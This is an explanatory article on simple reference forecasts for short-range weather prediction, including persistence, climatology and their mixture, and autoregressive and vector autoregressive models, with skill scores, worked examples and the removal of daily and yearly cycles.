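# Persistence, autoregressive and vector autoregressive benchmarks for short-range weather forecasts

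## What a benchmark forecast is and the terms it needs

A short-range weather forecast predicts the temperature, wind, pressure or rainfall at a place from a few minutes to about twelve hours ahead. A benchmark forecast, or reference forecast, is a deliberately simple forecast of the same quantity for the same time, which anyone can make from past observations with very little effort. A more elaborate method has to beat it. The simplest benchmark, called persistence, repeats the last observation. Two others, the autoregressive and vector autoregressive models, forecast with a weighted sum of recent observations, and a laptop can fit them in seconds.

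### Why an error figure needs a reference

Suppose a new method forecasts the temperature one hour ahead with an average error of 1 °C. Whether that is good depends on how much the temperature changes in an hour. Under thick cloud on a still night, it may change by only 0.3 °C, and copying the last reading would easily beat the new method. On a clear spring morning, the air may warm by 3 °C between eight and nine o'clock, and an error of 1 °C is respectable.

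The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group that maintains a handbook of scoring methods, distinguishes accuracy from skill. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the observations. Skill is accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, so a forecaster gets no credit for weather that is easy to predict. The two can differ widely, as in the group's made-up year of yes-or-no rain forecasts, which were right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days that year, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

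### Measuring error and skill

For quantities such as temperature, two measures of error do most of the work. Write $y_i$ for an observation, $\hat y_i$ for the forecast of it, and $N$ for the number of such pairs. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, and the root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat y_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}$$

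Both are in the units of the variable, so °C for temperature, but they treat large errors differently. In the RMSE, one error of 6 °C counts as much as thirty-six errors of 1 °C, which makes it the right choice if large errors do the most harm. It also favours cautious forecasts, because forecasts that stay close to the average rarely miss by much.

The skill score compares the error $E$ of the forecast with the error $E_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference, using the same measure on the same cases:

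$$SS = 1 - \frac{E}{E_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, 0.25 means the forecast's error is a quarter smaller than the reference's, and a negative score means the reference was better.

The working group's handbook includes ten days of temperatures and forecasts, which are enough for an example. The bottom row here adds persistence, assuming that the forecasters worked one day ahead:

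| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (°C) | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Persistence (°C) | – | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 |

Persistence has no earlier observation to repeat on day 1, so the comparison has to start on day 2 for both. Over the remaining nine days, the absolute errors total 22 °C for the forecasts and 41 °C for persistence. The MAEs are therefore 2.4 °C and 4.6 °C, and the skill score is 1 − 22/41 = 0.46. The score is 0.49 with RMSE and 0.74 with the mean square error, which is the RMSE before taking the root. All three scores describe the same nine forecasts, so a skill score means little unless its author names both the error measure and the reference.

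The choice of reference also matters. The handbook elsewhere assumes a long-term average of 14 °C for this example, and a forecast of 14 °C every day would have had an MAE of 4.8 °C, slightly worse than persistence. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the reference, which here is persistence. Nine days are too few to draw a firm conclusion, however, and the working group warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples.

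A modest skill score on the scale from 0 to 1 may be close to the best that anyone could achieve. According to *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, a paper chiefly about probabilistic forecasts, a perfect score is often unattainable because the forecaster never has the exact initial state.

### The vocabulary of a time series

Readings from one instrument at equal time steps, such as every ten minutes or every hour, form a time series $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_t$, where $y_t$ is the latest reading. The lead time, or horizon, is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for. We write $\hat y_{t+h}$ for the forecast made at time $t$ for $h$ steps later. Errors normally grow with lead time, so a skill score applies only to the lead time it was calculated for.

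Much of what a thermometer records is just the hour and the season. The long-run average for that hour and season is the climatology, $c_t$, and what remains after subtracting it is the anomaly:

$$x_t = y_t - c_t$$

If mid-July temperatures at a station average 24 °C in the afternoon and 14 °C at dawn, readings of 27 °C in the afternoon and 17 °C at dawn on the same day are both anomalies of +3 °C. The raw temperature differs by ten degrees but the anomaly is the same, which is why the autoregressive models work on anomalies.

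Autocorrelation measures how strongly a series resembles its own past. At lag $k$ it is the correlation between each value and the value $k$ steps before:

$$\rho_k = \text{corr}(x_t, x_{t-k})$$

The autocorrelation $\rho_k$ lies between −1 and 1. If the hourly temperature anomaly has $\rho_1 = 0.95$, then a station that is 4 °C warmer than usual now will on average be 3.8 °C warmer than usual an hour from now. The closer $\rho_k$ is to 1, the less a more complex method can improve the forecast at that lead time.

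All of this assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change with time. Raw temperature is not stationary, because July is warmer than January. Anomalies are much closer to stationary, though removing the average does not make temperature equally variable in winter and summer. Stationarity matters because a forecaster estimates a model's weights from last year's data and uses them tomorrow, which only works if the relation between one hour and the next has stayed the same.

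### From one past value to many

With these terms the three benchmarks take one line each:

$$\text{Persistence:}\quad \hat y_{t+h} = y_t$$

$$\text{AR}(p)\text{:}\quad x_t = \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \phi_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p x_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\text{VAR}(p)\text{:}\quad \mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{A}_1 \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{A}_2 \mathbf{x}_{t-2} + \dots + \mathbf{A}_p \mathbf{x}_{t-p} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

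Persistence uses a single past value and has no parameters to estimate. The autoregressive model AR($p$) uses the last $p$ values of the same series, each with its own weight $\phi$; the number $p$ is the lag order. The random error $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and is the part of the new value that cannot be predicted from the past, so a forecaster sets it to zero. To forecast more than one step ahead, the forecaster puts the first forecast back into the equation as if it were an observation and repeats.

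The textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models* shows that, with only one lag, the forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\phi^h x_t$. With an hourly weight $\phi$ of 0.9 and a present anomaly of +4 °C, the forecast anomaly is 3.6 °C after one hour, 2.1 °C after six and 1.1 °C after twelve. Persistence of the anomaly would forecast 4 °C at every lead time, and climatology would forecast zero. The AR(1) forecast starts near persistence and decays toward climatology at a rate estimated from the data.

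The vector autoregressive model VAR($p$) does the same for several series at once. Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is a column of anomalies, perhaps the temperature, pressure and wind at one station or the temperature at several stations, and each $\mathbf{A}_k$ is a square table of weights. For two stations and one lag, the line for the first station reads

$$x^{(1)}_t = a\,x^{(1)}_{t-1} + b\,x^{(2)}_{t-1} + \varepsilon^{(1)}_t$$

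If cold air usually arrives from the west and the second station lies west of the first, the second station cools first, and that early drop affects the forecast for the first station through the weight $b$. An AR model of the first station alone does not use the second station's temperature.

Persistence of the anomaly is an AR model with $\phi_1 = 1$ and all other weights at zero, and a set of separate AR models is a VAR model in which every series has weight only on its own past. So if the forecaster picks the weights that minimise the squared error one step ahead, the larger model cannot do worse than the simpler one on the data used for the fit. It can do worse on new data, because it has more weights to estimate from the same record.

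### Why weather models leave room for cheap methods

Weather services make most of their forecasts by numerical weather prediction, which solves the equations of the atmosphere on a computer grid. For the first few hours, a weighted sum of a few thermometer readings can often compete with this method, partly because the numerical forecast comes late.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a global model four times a day. In the timetable it published in May 2026, the analysis for midnight UTC, the estimated state of the atmosphere from which a forecast starts, reaches users at 05:40. The ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts from slightly different starting states, begins to arrive at 06:40. Most of the wait comes before the forecast itself is run. ECMWF first has to combine tens of millions of observations with model data, which takes several hours, according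 to its *Ensemble forecasts disseminated 40 minutes earlier*.

Faster forecasting models do not remove this delay. ECMWF also issues forecasts from a machine-learned model, but on the same timetable, starting at 05:45, and with values six hours apart. A user who wants the temperature at 06:45 has forecasts for 06:00 and noon but none in between. By 05:45, a station that reports every ten minutes has sent more than thirty readings since midnight, and persistence can use the latest one.

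Regional models are quicker. The Danish Meteorological Institute (DMI) runs one that usually delivers its first file 1 hour 35 minutes after the run starts and the complete set of surface fields after 2 hours 45 minutes (DMI, *Forecast Data Availability*). That is still longer than many of the lead times considered here. Nowcasting means making detailed forecasts from the present to six hours ahead. Schmid, Wang and Harou (2019) conclude in *Nowcasting Guidelines* that nowcasting systems have to stay comparatively simple, because physical models take long to compute and users need answers at once.

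The other reason is that a model forecasts for grid cells, not for individual stations. ECMWF's user guide advises treating a grid value as an average over a box of air and a span of time, not as the weather at the grid point. A station may sit in a frost hollow or a hundred metres above the average height of its cell, and then the model will have a regular error there even if it gets the large-scale weather right. The mismatch is worse for rain, because models have to forecast the average rainfall over an area, while forecasters usually check them against single gauges, as Zsoter, Göber and Richardson (2007) note in *Could a perfect model ever satisfy the forecaster?* Statistical correction can remove part of the regular error. Persistence and the autoregressive models don't have this error, because they start from the station's own readings.

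These benchmarks have no information about weather that has not yet reached the instruments they use. A front still out at sea is in the weather model but not in the station's record, so the weather model has to become more accurate than the benchmarks at some lead time.

### Where autoregressive models came from

The two people behind the autoregressive method were working on problems other than forecasting the next few hours. In the 1920s many scientists searched weather and astronomical records for fixed cycles, assuming that random errors merely blurred a regular underlying wave. The British statistician George Udny Yule thought this assumption was wrong for sunspots, whose numbers rise and fall over roughly eleven years but not at exactly regular intervals.

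Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, asked the reader to imagine boys pelting a pendulum with peas while an automatic recorder tracks its swing. Each pea changes the swing and so affects all the later motion, whereas an error in reading the pendulum's position would not. The recorded curve stays smooth, but its height and timing vary. Yule built an artificial series of this kind, using dice throws in place of peas and a true period of ten steps, and found single waves lasting from 8.57 to 11.29 steps.

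For the real sunspot numbers of 1749 to 1924 he then regressed each year on the two years before. In anomalies from the mean, his result was

$$x_t = 1.34254\,x_{t-1} - 0.65504\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is an AR(2) model, and its negative second weight makes the forecast depend on whether the sunspot number is rising or falling. Suppose the number is 50 points above average this year. If it was 30 above average last year, the equation gives 47 above average for next year. If it was 70 above, the equation gives 21. Persistence gives 50 in both cases. The random errors left over had a standard deviation of 15.41 points, compared with 34.66 for the sunspot series. That is an RMSE skill score of 0.56 relative to forecasting the average every year, which slightly overstates the model's skill because it is calculated on the same years that Yule used to find the weights.

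Gilbert Walker, a Cambridge mathematician, brought the idea into meteorology. He took charge of the Indian Meteorological Department in 1904 and spent two decades looking for ways to predict the monsoon. He found that air pressure over the Pacific and Indian Oceans tends to move in opposite directions, a pattern he named the Southern Oscillation, and he wanted to know whether the pressure at Darwin, in northern Australia, had a natural period. He thought two lags were too few, so in 1931 he extended Yule's model to any number of lags and gave the general form of the equations that link the weights to the autocorrelations, now called the Yule-Walker equations. Katz (2002) describes this history in *Sir Gilbert Walker and a Connection between El Niño and Statistics*.

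Walker's data were 177 seasonal averages of Darwin pressure from 1882 to 1926. He first subtracted the mean of each season, so he too was working with anomalies. He fitted a curve to the autocorrelations by trial and error, then converted the curve into an equation, which gave him a model with four lags. In 1938 the Swedish statistician Herman Wold showed that Walker's curve did not correspond to any autoregressive process. Wold also thought that a single lag described the Darwin pressure fairly well, and doubted that adding earlier values would help much.

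## Forecasts that need no fitting: persistence, climatology and their mixture

Walker's model of the pressure at Darwin used four past values, but the three forecasts in this section use at most one. Climatology forecasts the long-term average, persistence forecasts the latest reading, and the mixture is a weighted average of the two. The mixture needs one correlation from the station's past record but no model fitting. Simple algebra gives the error of each forecast and shows how little a better method can gain over persistence at short lead times.

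### The error of each forecast

Take the anomalies at one station. Their variance is $s^2$, so $s$ is the typical size of a departure from the average. Let $r$ be the autocorrelation at the lead time, that is, between the anomalies $x_t$ and $x_{t+h}$. Angle brackets stand for the average over many forecasts. If the series is stationary, then

$$\langle x_t^2\rangle = \langle x_{t+h}^2\rangle = s^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle x_t\,x_{t+h}\rangle = r s^2$$

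Climatology forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its error is the whole anomaly and its mean square error is $s^2$ at every lead time. Persistence forecasts $x_t$, and its mean square error is

$$\langle (x_{t+h}-x_t)^2\rangle = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2(1-r)s^2$$

The error of persistence is zero when $r=1$. When $r=0$ it is $2s^2$, twice that of climatology, because the present reading is then uncorrelated with the later one and its variance adds to the error.

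The mixture multiplies the present anomaly by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives climatology and a weight of 1 gives persistence. Its mean square error is

$$\langle (x_{t+h}-w x_t)^2\rangle = s^2(1-2wr+w^2) = s^2\left[(1-r^2)+(w-r)^2\right]$$

The weight appears only in the last term, which is zero when $w=r$. The best weight is therefore the autocorrelation, and the best mixture has a mean square error of $(1-r^2)s^2$.

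The same line shows what climatology and persistence lose by using the wrong weight. Climatology, with $w=0$, has an extra error of $r^2s^2$, and persistence, with $w=1$, has an extra error of $(1-r)^2s^2$. The two are equal at $r=0.5$, so persistence beats climatology only when the autocorrelation is above 0.5. Dividing the mixture's error by that of persistence gives

$$\frac{(1-r^2)s^2}{2(1-r)s^2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

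so the mixture cuts the squared error of persistence by the fraction $(1-r)/2$. Here are the three forecasts for a station where $s$ is 5 °C, with mean square errors in °C² and the RMSE in brackets:

| Autocorrelation $r$ | Climatology | Persistence | Mixture | Cut in squared error from persistence to mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25.0 (5.00 °C) | 2.5 (1.58 °C) | 2.44 (1.56 °C) | 2.5% |
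| 0.70 | 25.0 (5.00 °C) | 15.0 (3.87 °C) | 12.75 (3.57 °C) | 15% |
| 0.40 | 25.0 (5.00 °C) | 30.0 (5.48 °C) | 21.0 (4.58 °C) | 30% |

At $r=0.95$, the best weight lowers the RMSE by 0.02 °C, too little to notice. The simplest reason persistence is hard to beat at short lead times is that, when the autocorrelation is close to 1, even the best weighting of the latest reading barely improves on copying it. A method that does much better must use information from older readings, other instruments or a weather model.

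At $r=0.40$ persistence is worse than forecasting the average every day, and its RMSE keeps growing with lead time towards $\sqrt2\,s$, which ECMWF describes as 41% above the error level of climatology. Numerical forecasts approach the same level at long range, according to ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, because they still predict large departures from the average when they can no longer predict where those departures will occur.

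Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, calculated when climatology becomes more accurate than persistence. They used an artificial series from an AR(1) model, in which each anomaly is a fraction $a$ of the previous one plus random noise. The autocorrelation after $h$ steps is $a^h$, which falls to 0.5, the crossover point, after $\ln 2/\ln(1/a)$ steps. That is 3.1 steps for $a=0.8$, and 6.6 hours for the hourly weight of 0.9 in the earlier AR(1) example.

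They also split the persistence error into a random part, $(1-r^2)s^2$, and a systematic part, $(1-r)^2s^2$. The systematic part arises because anomalies shrink on average and persistence does not account for this. With $r=0.7$, a station that is 10 °C warmer than usual will on average be 7 °C warmer than usual at the forecast time, but persistence still forecasts an anomaly of 10 °C. The expected squared error of persistence therefore grows with the size of the starting anomaly. In the artificial series, with $s$ at 5 °C, persistence has a mean square error of 12.75 °C² when it starts from an average reading and 21.75 °C² when it starts from an anomaly of 10 °C. The mixture has 12.75 °C² in both cases.

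### A check against Hamburg temperatures

The formulas assume a stationary series, which real weather is only roughly. Raible, Bischof and colleagues (1999), in *Statistical Single-Station Short-Term Forecasting of Temperature and Probability of Precipitation*, published what is needed to test them. They took six-hourly temperatures at Hamburg, subtracted the average for each calendar day and observation hour, and scored simple forecasts on the years 1980 to 1995. Climatology had an RMSE of 3.9 °C. The table compares their measured errors for persistence of the anomaly and for the mixture with the errors that the formulas give from 3.9 °C and the measured correlation:

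| Lead time | Correlation | Persistence, measured (°C) | Persistence, formula (°C) | Mixture, measured (°C) | Mixture, formula (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.844 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 hours | 0.731 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 18 hours | 0.705 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 24 hours | 0.690 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Seven of the eight figures agree to the last digit, so a forecaster who knows the standard deviation of the anomalies and their autocorrelation can predict how accurate persistence, climatology and their mixture will be before making any forecasts. Persistence is much more accurate than climatology for the whole day, and the mixture improves on persistence by 0.1 or 0.2 °C.

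### The mixture is an AR(1) forecast

Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, reach the same mixture from the autoregressive side. They write an AR(1) model that jumps straight to the lead time:

$$x_{t+h} = \alpha\,x_t + \omega_{t+h}$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_t$ and averaging gives $rs^2 = \alpha s^2$, or $\alpha = r$, because the random error $\omega_{t+h}$ is uncorrelated with $x_t$. The AR(1) model therefore has the same weight as the best mixture. The equation $\alpha = r$ is the simplest case of the Yule-Walker equations, with one weight and one autocorrelation. With $r=0.7$ and a constant average, the forecast is 0.7 times the last reading plus 0.3 times the average, and the expected squared error is about half the variance.

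The earlier AR(1) example instead applied a one-step weight repeatedly. The two methods agree if the autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor at every step, but the autocorrelation of the Hamburg temperatures does not. Applying their six-hour correlation of 0.844 four times gives a weight of 0.51 at 24 hours, but the measured correlation at 24 hours is 0.69, so the repeated model returns to the average too fast. The smaller weight would raise the 24-hour RMSE only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.9 °C. The table has 2.9 °C there, so Raible and colleagues may have carried a six-hour model forward, though rounding could also explain it. Models with more lags, covered later, are another way to handle a slow decay.

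Real errors will usually be somewhat larger than the formula gives. Voyant and colleagues mention that instruments are noisy and that weather need not follow an AR(1) model.

### Which of the three should be the reference

Murphy argued in 1992 that the mixture should be the reference for skill scores, because it is never less accurate than persistence or climatology and, according to him, most meteorologists agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. He gave formulas for the errors of all three methods and for the corresponding skill scores. Meteorologists had known for more than thirty years when climatology beats persistence and that a combination beats both, and Murphy found it surprising that this had hardly affected how they scored forecasts. He expected the scores of many operational forecasts to fall if the mixture became the reference.

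How far they fall depends on $r$. Suppose a new method cuts the squared error of persistence by 20%. These are its skill scores, based on mean square error, against each reference:

| Autocorrelation $r$ | Against climatology | Against persistence | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

When the autocorrelation is high, persistence and the mixture are about equally hard to beat, but climatology is so easy to beat that it makes an ordinary method look very good. When the autocorrelation is low, a method can beat persistence by 20% and still be worse than the mixture, which needs only one multiplication.

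In the Hamburg study, Raible and colleagues tested, besides the simple forecasts, a regression on twelve predictors, including temperature, cloud, wind and pressure at the station. At six hours its RMSE was 1.7 °C. Its skill scores, again based on mean square error, were 0.81 against climatology, 0.40 against persistence and 0.34 against the mixture. At 24 hours the three scores were 0.52, 0.24 and 0.13.

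In *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, Mittermaier (2008) studied how the choice of reference affects the measured skill of an operational weather model. She scored the Met Office's 2006 forecasts of rain, cloud cover and visibility with two measures for yes-or-no forecasts, the equitable threat score, which compares them with random guessing, and the odds ratio benefit skill score, which compares them with persistence. Persistence was harder to beat than random guessing. In a 2007 conference abstract, *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, she argued that an expensive model ought to show its added value over the forecast that tomorrow will be like today, and conceded that this may make the model look worse.

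She also found that persistence has a drawback as a reference, because its error varies with the weather and the skill score varies with it. Take a forecast with a mean square error of 2 °C² and let $s$ be 5 °C. In a settled month with $r=0.95$, persistence has an error of 2.5 °C² and the skill score is 0.20. In a changeable month with $r=0.90$, persistence has an error of 5 °C² and the score is 0.60. The forecast is equally accurate in both months, and against climatology it scores 0.92 in both. A plot of a skill score from year to year should therefore also show the error of the reference.

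There are other arguments against a demanding reference. At $r=0.95$, persistence already removes 90% of climatology's squared error, but only where someone maintains an instrument and the reading arrives on time. A method that merely matches persistence has a skill score of zero but may be very useful a few kilometres away, where there is no instrument. Persistence is also easy to explain and reproduce. The Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry defines it in one sentence, whereas two authors who build the mixture from different years of data will get slightly different references. Persistence is also the only one of the three forecasts available at a new station with no past record.

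The mixture also forecasts conditions closer to average than the latest reading. At $r=0.40$, after a reading 10 °C below average, it forecasts 4 °C below average. Shrinking the departure this way minimises the squared error over a whole year, but it makes the mixture a poor benchmark for warnings of severe frost.

Solar power forecasters have taken up Murphy's proposal more than most. In AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019), Dazhi Yang complained that "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible". His *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) identifies the autocorrelation at the lead time as the main guide to choosing a reference. His *Standard of reference* (2019), which uses a year of day-ahead forecasts at 32 sites, recommends the mixture. *Verification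 of deterministic solar forecasts* (Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues, 2020) recommends the same reference together with the RMSE. According to AIP Publishing, Yang made one exception, preferring a form of persistence when the aim is to see how well a forecast distinguishes between different situations.

Reporting the score against both persistence and the mixture costs one extra column and meets most of these objections.

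### Forms of persistence and the variables they suit

Literal persistence, which repeats the last reading, suits quantities with little daily cycle, such as air pressure outside the tropics. It also works for temperature ten minutes ahead, because the daily cycle changes temperature very little in that time. Over several hours, the daily cycle makes it fail for temperature even in steady weather, since a dawn reading is a bad forecast for the afternoon.

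Persistence of the anomaly corrects this. It adds the present departure from the average to the average for the hour of the forecast:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = c_{t+h} + (y_t - c_t)$$

At the station with July averages of 14 °C at dawn and 24 °C in the afternoon, a dawn reading of 17 °C is 3 °C above average, so the afternoon forecast is 27 °C. Literal persistence gives 17 °C. Anomaly persistence is the appropriate form for temperature forecasts more than about an hour ahead, and the error formulas above apply to it. It requires a good estimate of the average $c_t$ for each hour and season, which the next section covers. Multiplying the bracket by the weight $r$ gives the mixture. Seasonal climate forecasters use the same method for sea surface temperature, which changes far more slowly. Barnston (2010) describes forecasts outside the tropics that take last month's anomaly, let it decay with a time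 constant of three months, and add it to the seasonal average. About 72% of the anomaly is left after one month and 37% after three.

A forecaster without a long record can repeat the reading from the same hour yesterday, which already includes the daily cycle. This is common for solar power. *PVNet* (2019), for example, compares its neural network with the output 24 hours earlier. Because the reading is a day old, its error is nearly that of anomaly persistence at a lead time of 24 hours, however short the actual lead time is. In Hamburg that would be 3.1 °C, compared with 2.2 °C for anomaly persistence at six hours. Yesterday's reading is therefore a reasonable reference for the day ahead but a weak one for the next few hours.

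Sunshine needs a different correction, because clouds remove a share of the sunlight, and the amount lost depends on the height of the sun. Solar forecasters start from a clear-sky model, which calculates the radiation $I^{\text{cs}}$ that would reach level ground under a cloudless sky at a given place and time. The clear-sky index is the measured radiation $I$ divided by that value:

$$k_t = \frac{I_t}{I^{\text{cs}}_t}$$

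An index of 1 means a cloudless sky and 0.3 a heavily overcast one. It can briefly exceed 1 when bright clouds reflect extra light onto the sensor. Clear-sky persistence assumes that the index stays the same. As *Time series modeling and large scale global solar radiation forecasting* (2014) puts it in a formula, the forecaster multiplies the last reading by the ratio of the two clear-sky values:

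$$\hat I_{t+h} = I_t\,\frac{I^{\text{cs}}_{t+h}}{I^{\text{cs}}_t}$$

Suppose a sensor measures 300 watts per square metre at nine o'clock, when a clear sky would give 500, and a clear sky at noon would give 900. The index is 300/500 = 0.6, so the noon forecast is 0.6 × 900 = 540 watts per square metre, whereas literal persistence would forecast 300. The index is unreliable near sunrise and sunset, when the measured and clear-sky values are both tiny and a small timing error can change their ratio sharply. Voyant and colleagues therefore leave out readings taken with the sun less than 5° above the horizon when they score forecasts, and their clear-sky persistence forecast uses the last daylight reading when the current one falls at night.

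The index also works for the output of a solar plant. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* (2026) tests four-hour forecasts that carry forward the ratio of the plant's power to an estimated upper envelope for that time of day. The ratio can still be informative hours later, when a morning reading in megawatts is out of date. The forecast error is the envelope at the target time multiplied by the change in the ratio. The ratio also reflects dirt on the panels, which lasts longer than a cloud. Adding this forecast to a model with several other inputs lowered the normalised mean absolute error by 0.45 to 0.58 points in each of three test periods.

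The mixture also applies to the index, with the average index replacing the average temperature. Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, compared these references at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda of south-eastern South America, using measurements from 2020. On hourly data, the mixture was clearly the best reference by squared error, nearly as good as a regression on the last five values. By absolute error, plain clear-sky persistence was competitive up to about three hours ahead. The two measures can disagree because the weight $r$ is the best choice only for squared error, as derived above. When the sky stays clear for hours, copying the index is almost exactly right, while the mixture pulls every forecast down toward the average.

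Authors use the names of these forecasts inconsistently. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) points out that some use "smart persistence" for clear-sky persistence and others for the average of the last few values of the clear-sky index, with more values for longer lead times. Averaging a single value gives persistence, and averaging very many gives something close to climatology, so an author who reports skill against "smart persistence" should give the formula.

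Wind speed has a weaker daily cycle than temperature at many stations, and its autocorrelation often fades within hours, so mixing persistence with climatology matters more for wind than the form of persistence. Removing the daily cycle by subtraction can also produce negative wind speeds. If the average wind is 5 metres per second in the afternoon and 2 at dawn, an afternoon reading of 1 gives an anomaly of −4 and a dawn forecast of −2 metres per second. Dividing by the average, as Voyant and colleagues do, gives a ratio of 0.2 and a forecast of 0.4 metres per second. Ratios are unsuitable for temperature in degrees Celsius because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

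These formulas suit rain least. Most rain readings are zero and a few are large, so the average is a light drizzle that is rarely observed. Climatology can have a reasonable squared error for rain even though it is wrong at almost every hour, while persistence repeats the last reading and so forecasts amounts that do occur.

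## Preparing the series: removing daily and yearly cycles

Anomaly persistence, its mixture with climatology, and autoregressive (AR) models all depend on a good average for each hour and season. AR models also need a roughly stationary series, which raw hourly temperature is not. The forecaster therefore estimates the daily and yearly cycles, subtracts them, and fits the model to the remainder.

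### What the daily cycle does to a raw series

Suppose that July temperature follows a smooth daily wave between 14 °C and 24 °C, plus anomalies with a standard deviation of 3 °C and an hourly weight of 0.9. The wave has an amplitude of 5 °C and hence a variance of 5²/2 = 12.5 °C², more than the 9 °C² of the anomalies. The autocorrelation of the raw readings $k$ hours apart is then

$$\rho_k^{\text{raw}} = \frac{12.5\cos(2\pi k/24) + 9\times 0.9^k}{21.5}$$

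| Lag (hours) | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 0.94 | 0.22 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| Anomalies | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The raw temperature readings mostly reflect the daily cycle. Readings 24 hours apart have a correlation of 0.61, mainly because they are taken at the same time of day, since a warm spell has almost died out after a day.

An AR model of the raw readings has to estimate the daily cycle from past values. Yesterday's three o'clock reading helps to forecast today's, but it also contains yesterday's anomaly, which adds noise to the estimate. Averaging the three o'clock readings of five days cuts the variance of that noise to about a fifth. Each further day of lags therefore lowers the misfit a little, and the Akaike criterion may not reach its minimum until the model has a hundred or more coefficients.

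A short model that ignores the cycle simply forecasts less well. Gneiting, Larson and colleagues (2004), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center*, forecast the hourly wind two hours ahead at Vansycle, a ridge in Oregon. They fitted AR models with at most four lags, once to the raw speeds and once after removing the daily cycle. These are the RMSEs for 2003 in metres per second:

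| Month | Persistence | AR, raw speeds | AR, cycle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| June | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| July | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| August | 2.27 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| September | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| October | 2.38 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| November | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

At Vansycle, removing the daily cycle roughly doubled the model's gain over persistence in July, from 0.18 to 0.37 metres per second. It did not help in November, because the daily wind cycle there comes from summer heating, and the mean absolute error rose slightly, from 1.51 to 1.53 metres per second. So a forecaster should check that a cycle exists before removing it.

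### The procedure in order

Gneiting and colleagues ran three tests on their ten-minute readings. A range test finds impossible values, a step test finds impossible jumps, and a persistence test finds values that do not change. They checked by hand wherever three or more readings in a row were identical, and found wind sensors that freezing rain had frozen near zero. Stuck sensors matter especially here because they give the persistence forecast a perfect score. The number of identical readings that prompts a check has to suit the instrument, however. Alexander (2009), in *Wind Speed Prediction via Time Series Modeling*, found, for example, that 24.5% of hourly speeds at the airport of Williamsport, Pennsylvania, equalled the reading an hour before.

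In a model with five lags, one missing hour removes six cases from the fit, one in which it is the target and five in which it is a predictor. Alexander dropped all such cases from his record of about 150,000 hours. Deleting only the empty row would be wrong, because readings two hours apart would then count as one hour apart. Filling the gap by linear interpolation is harmless in a fit if gaps are rare, but in a test it uses the reading after the gap, which a forecaster would not have had yet.

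**Regular time steps.** Readings must be evenly spaced in time and either all instantaneous values or all averages. Daylight saving time shifts the daily cycle by an hour, so it is best to use standard time or UTC throughout. Averaging also sets a minimum lead time. With hourly averages, real-time forecasts are possible only at lead times of two hours or more, according to Gneiting and colleagues.

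**The cycles.** A few sine and cosine terms describe a smooth cycle with few coefficients. With $h_t$ for the hour of the day and $d_t$ for the day of the year, the climatology is

$$c_t = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[a_j\cos\frac{2\pi j h_t}{24} + b_j\sin\frac{2\pi j h_t}{24}\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a'_k\cos\frac{2\pi k d_t}{365} + b'_k\sin\frac{2\pi k d_t}{365}\right]$$

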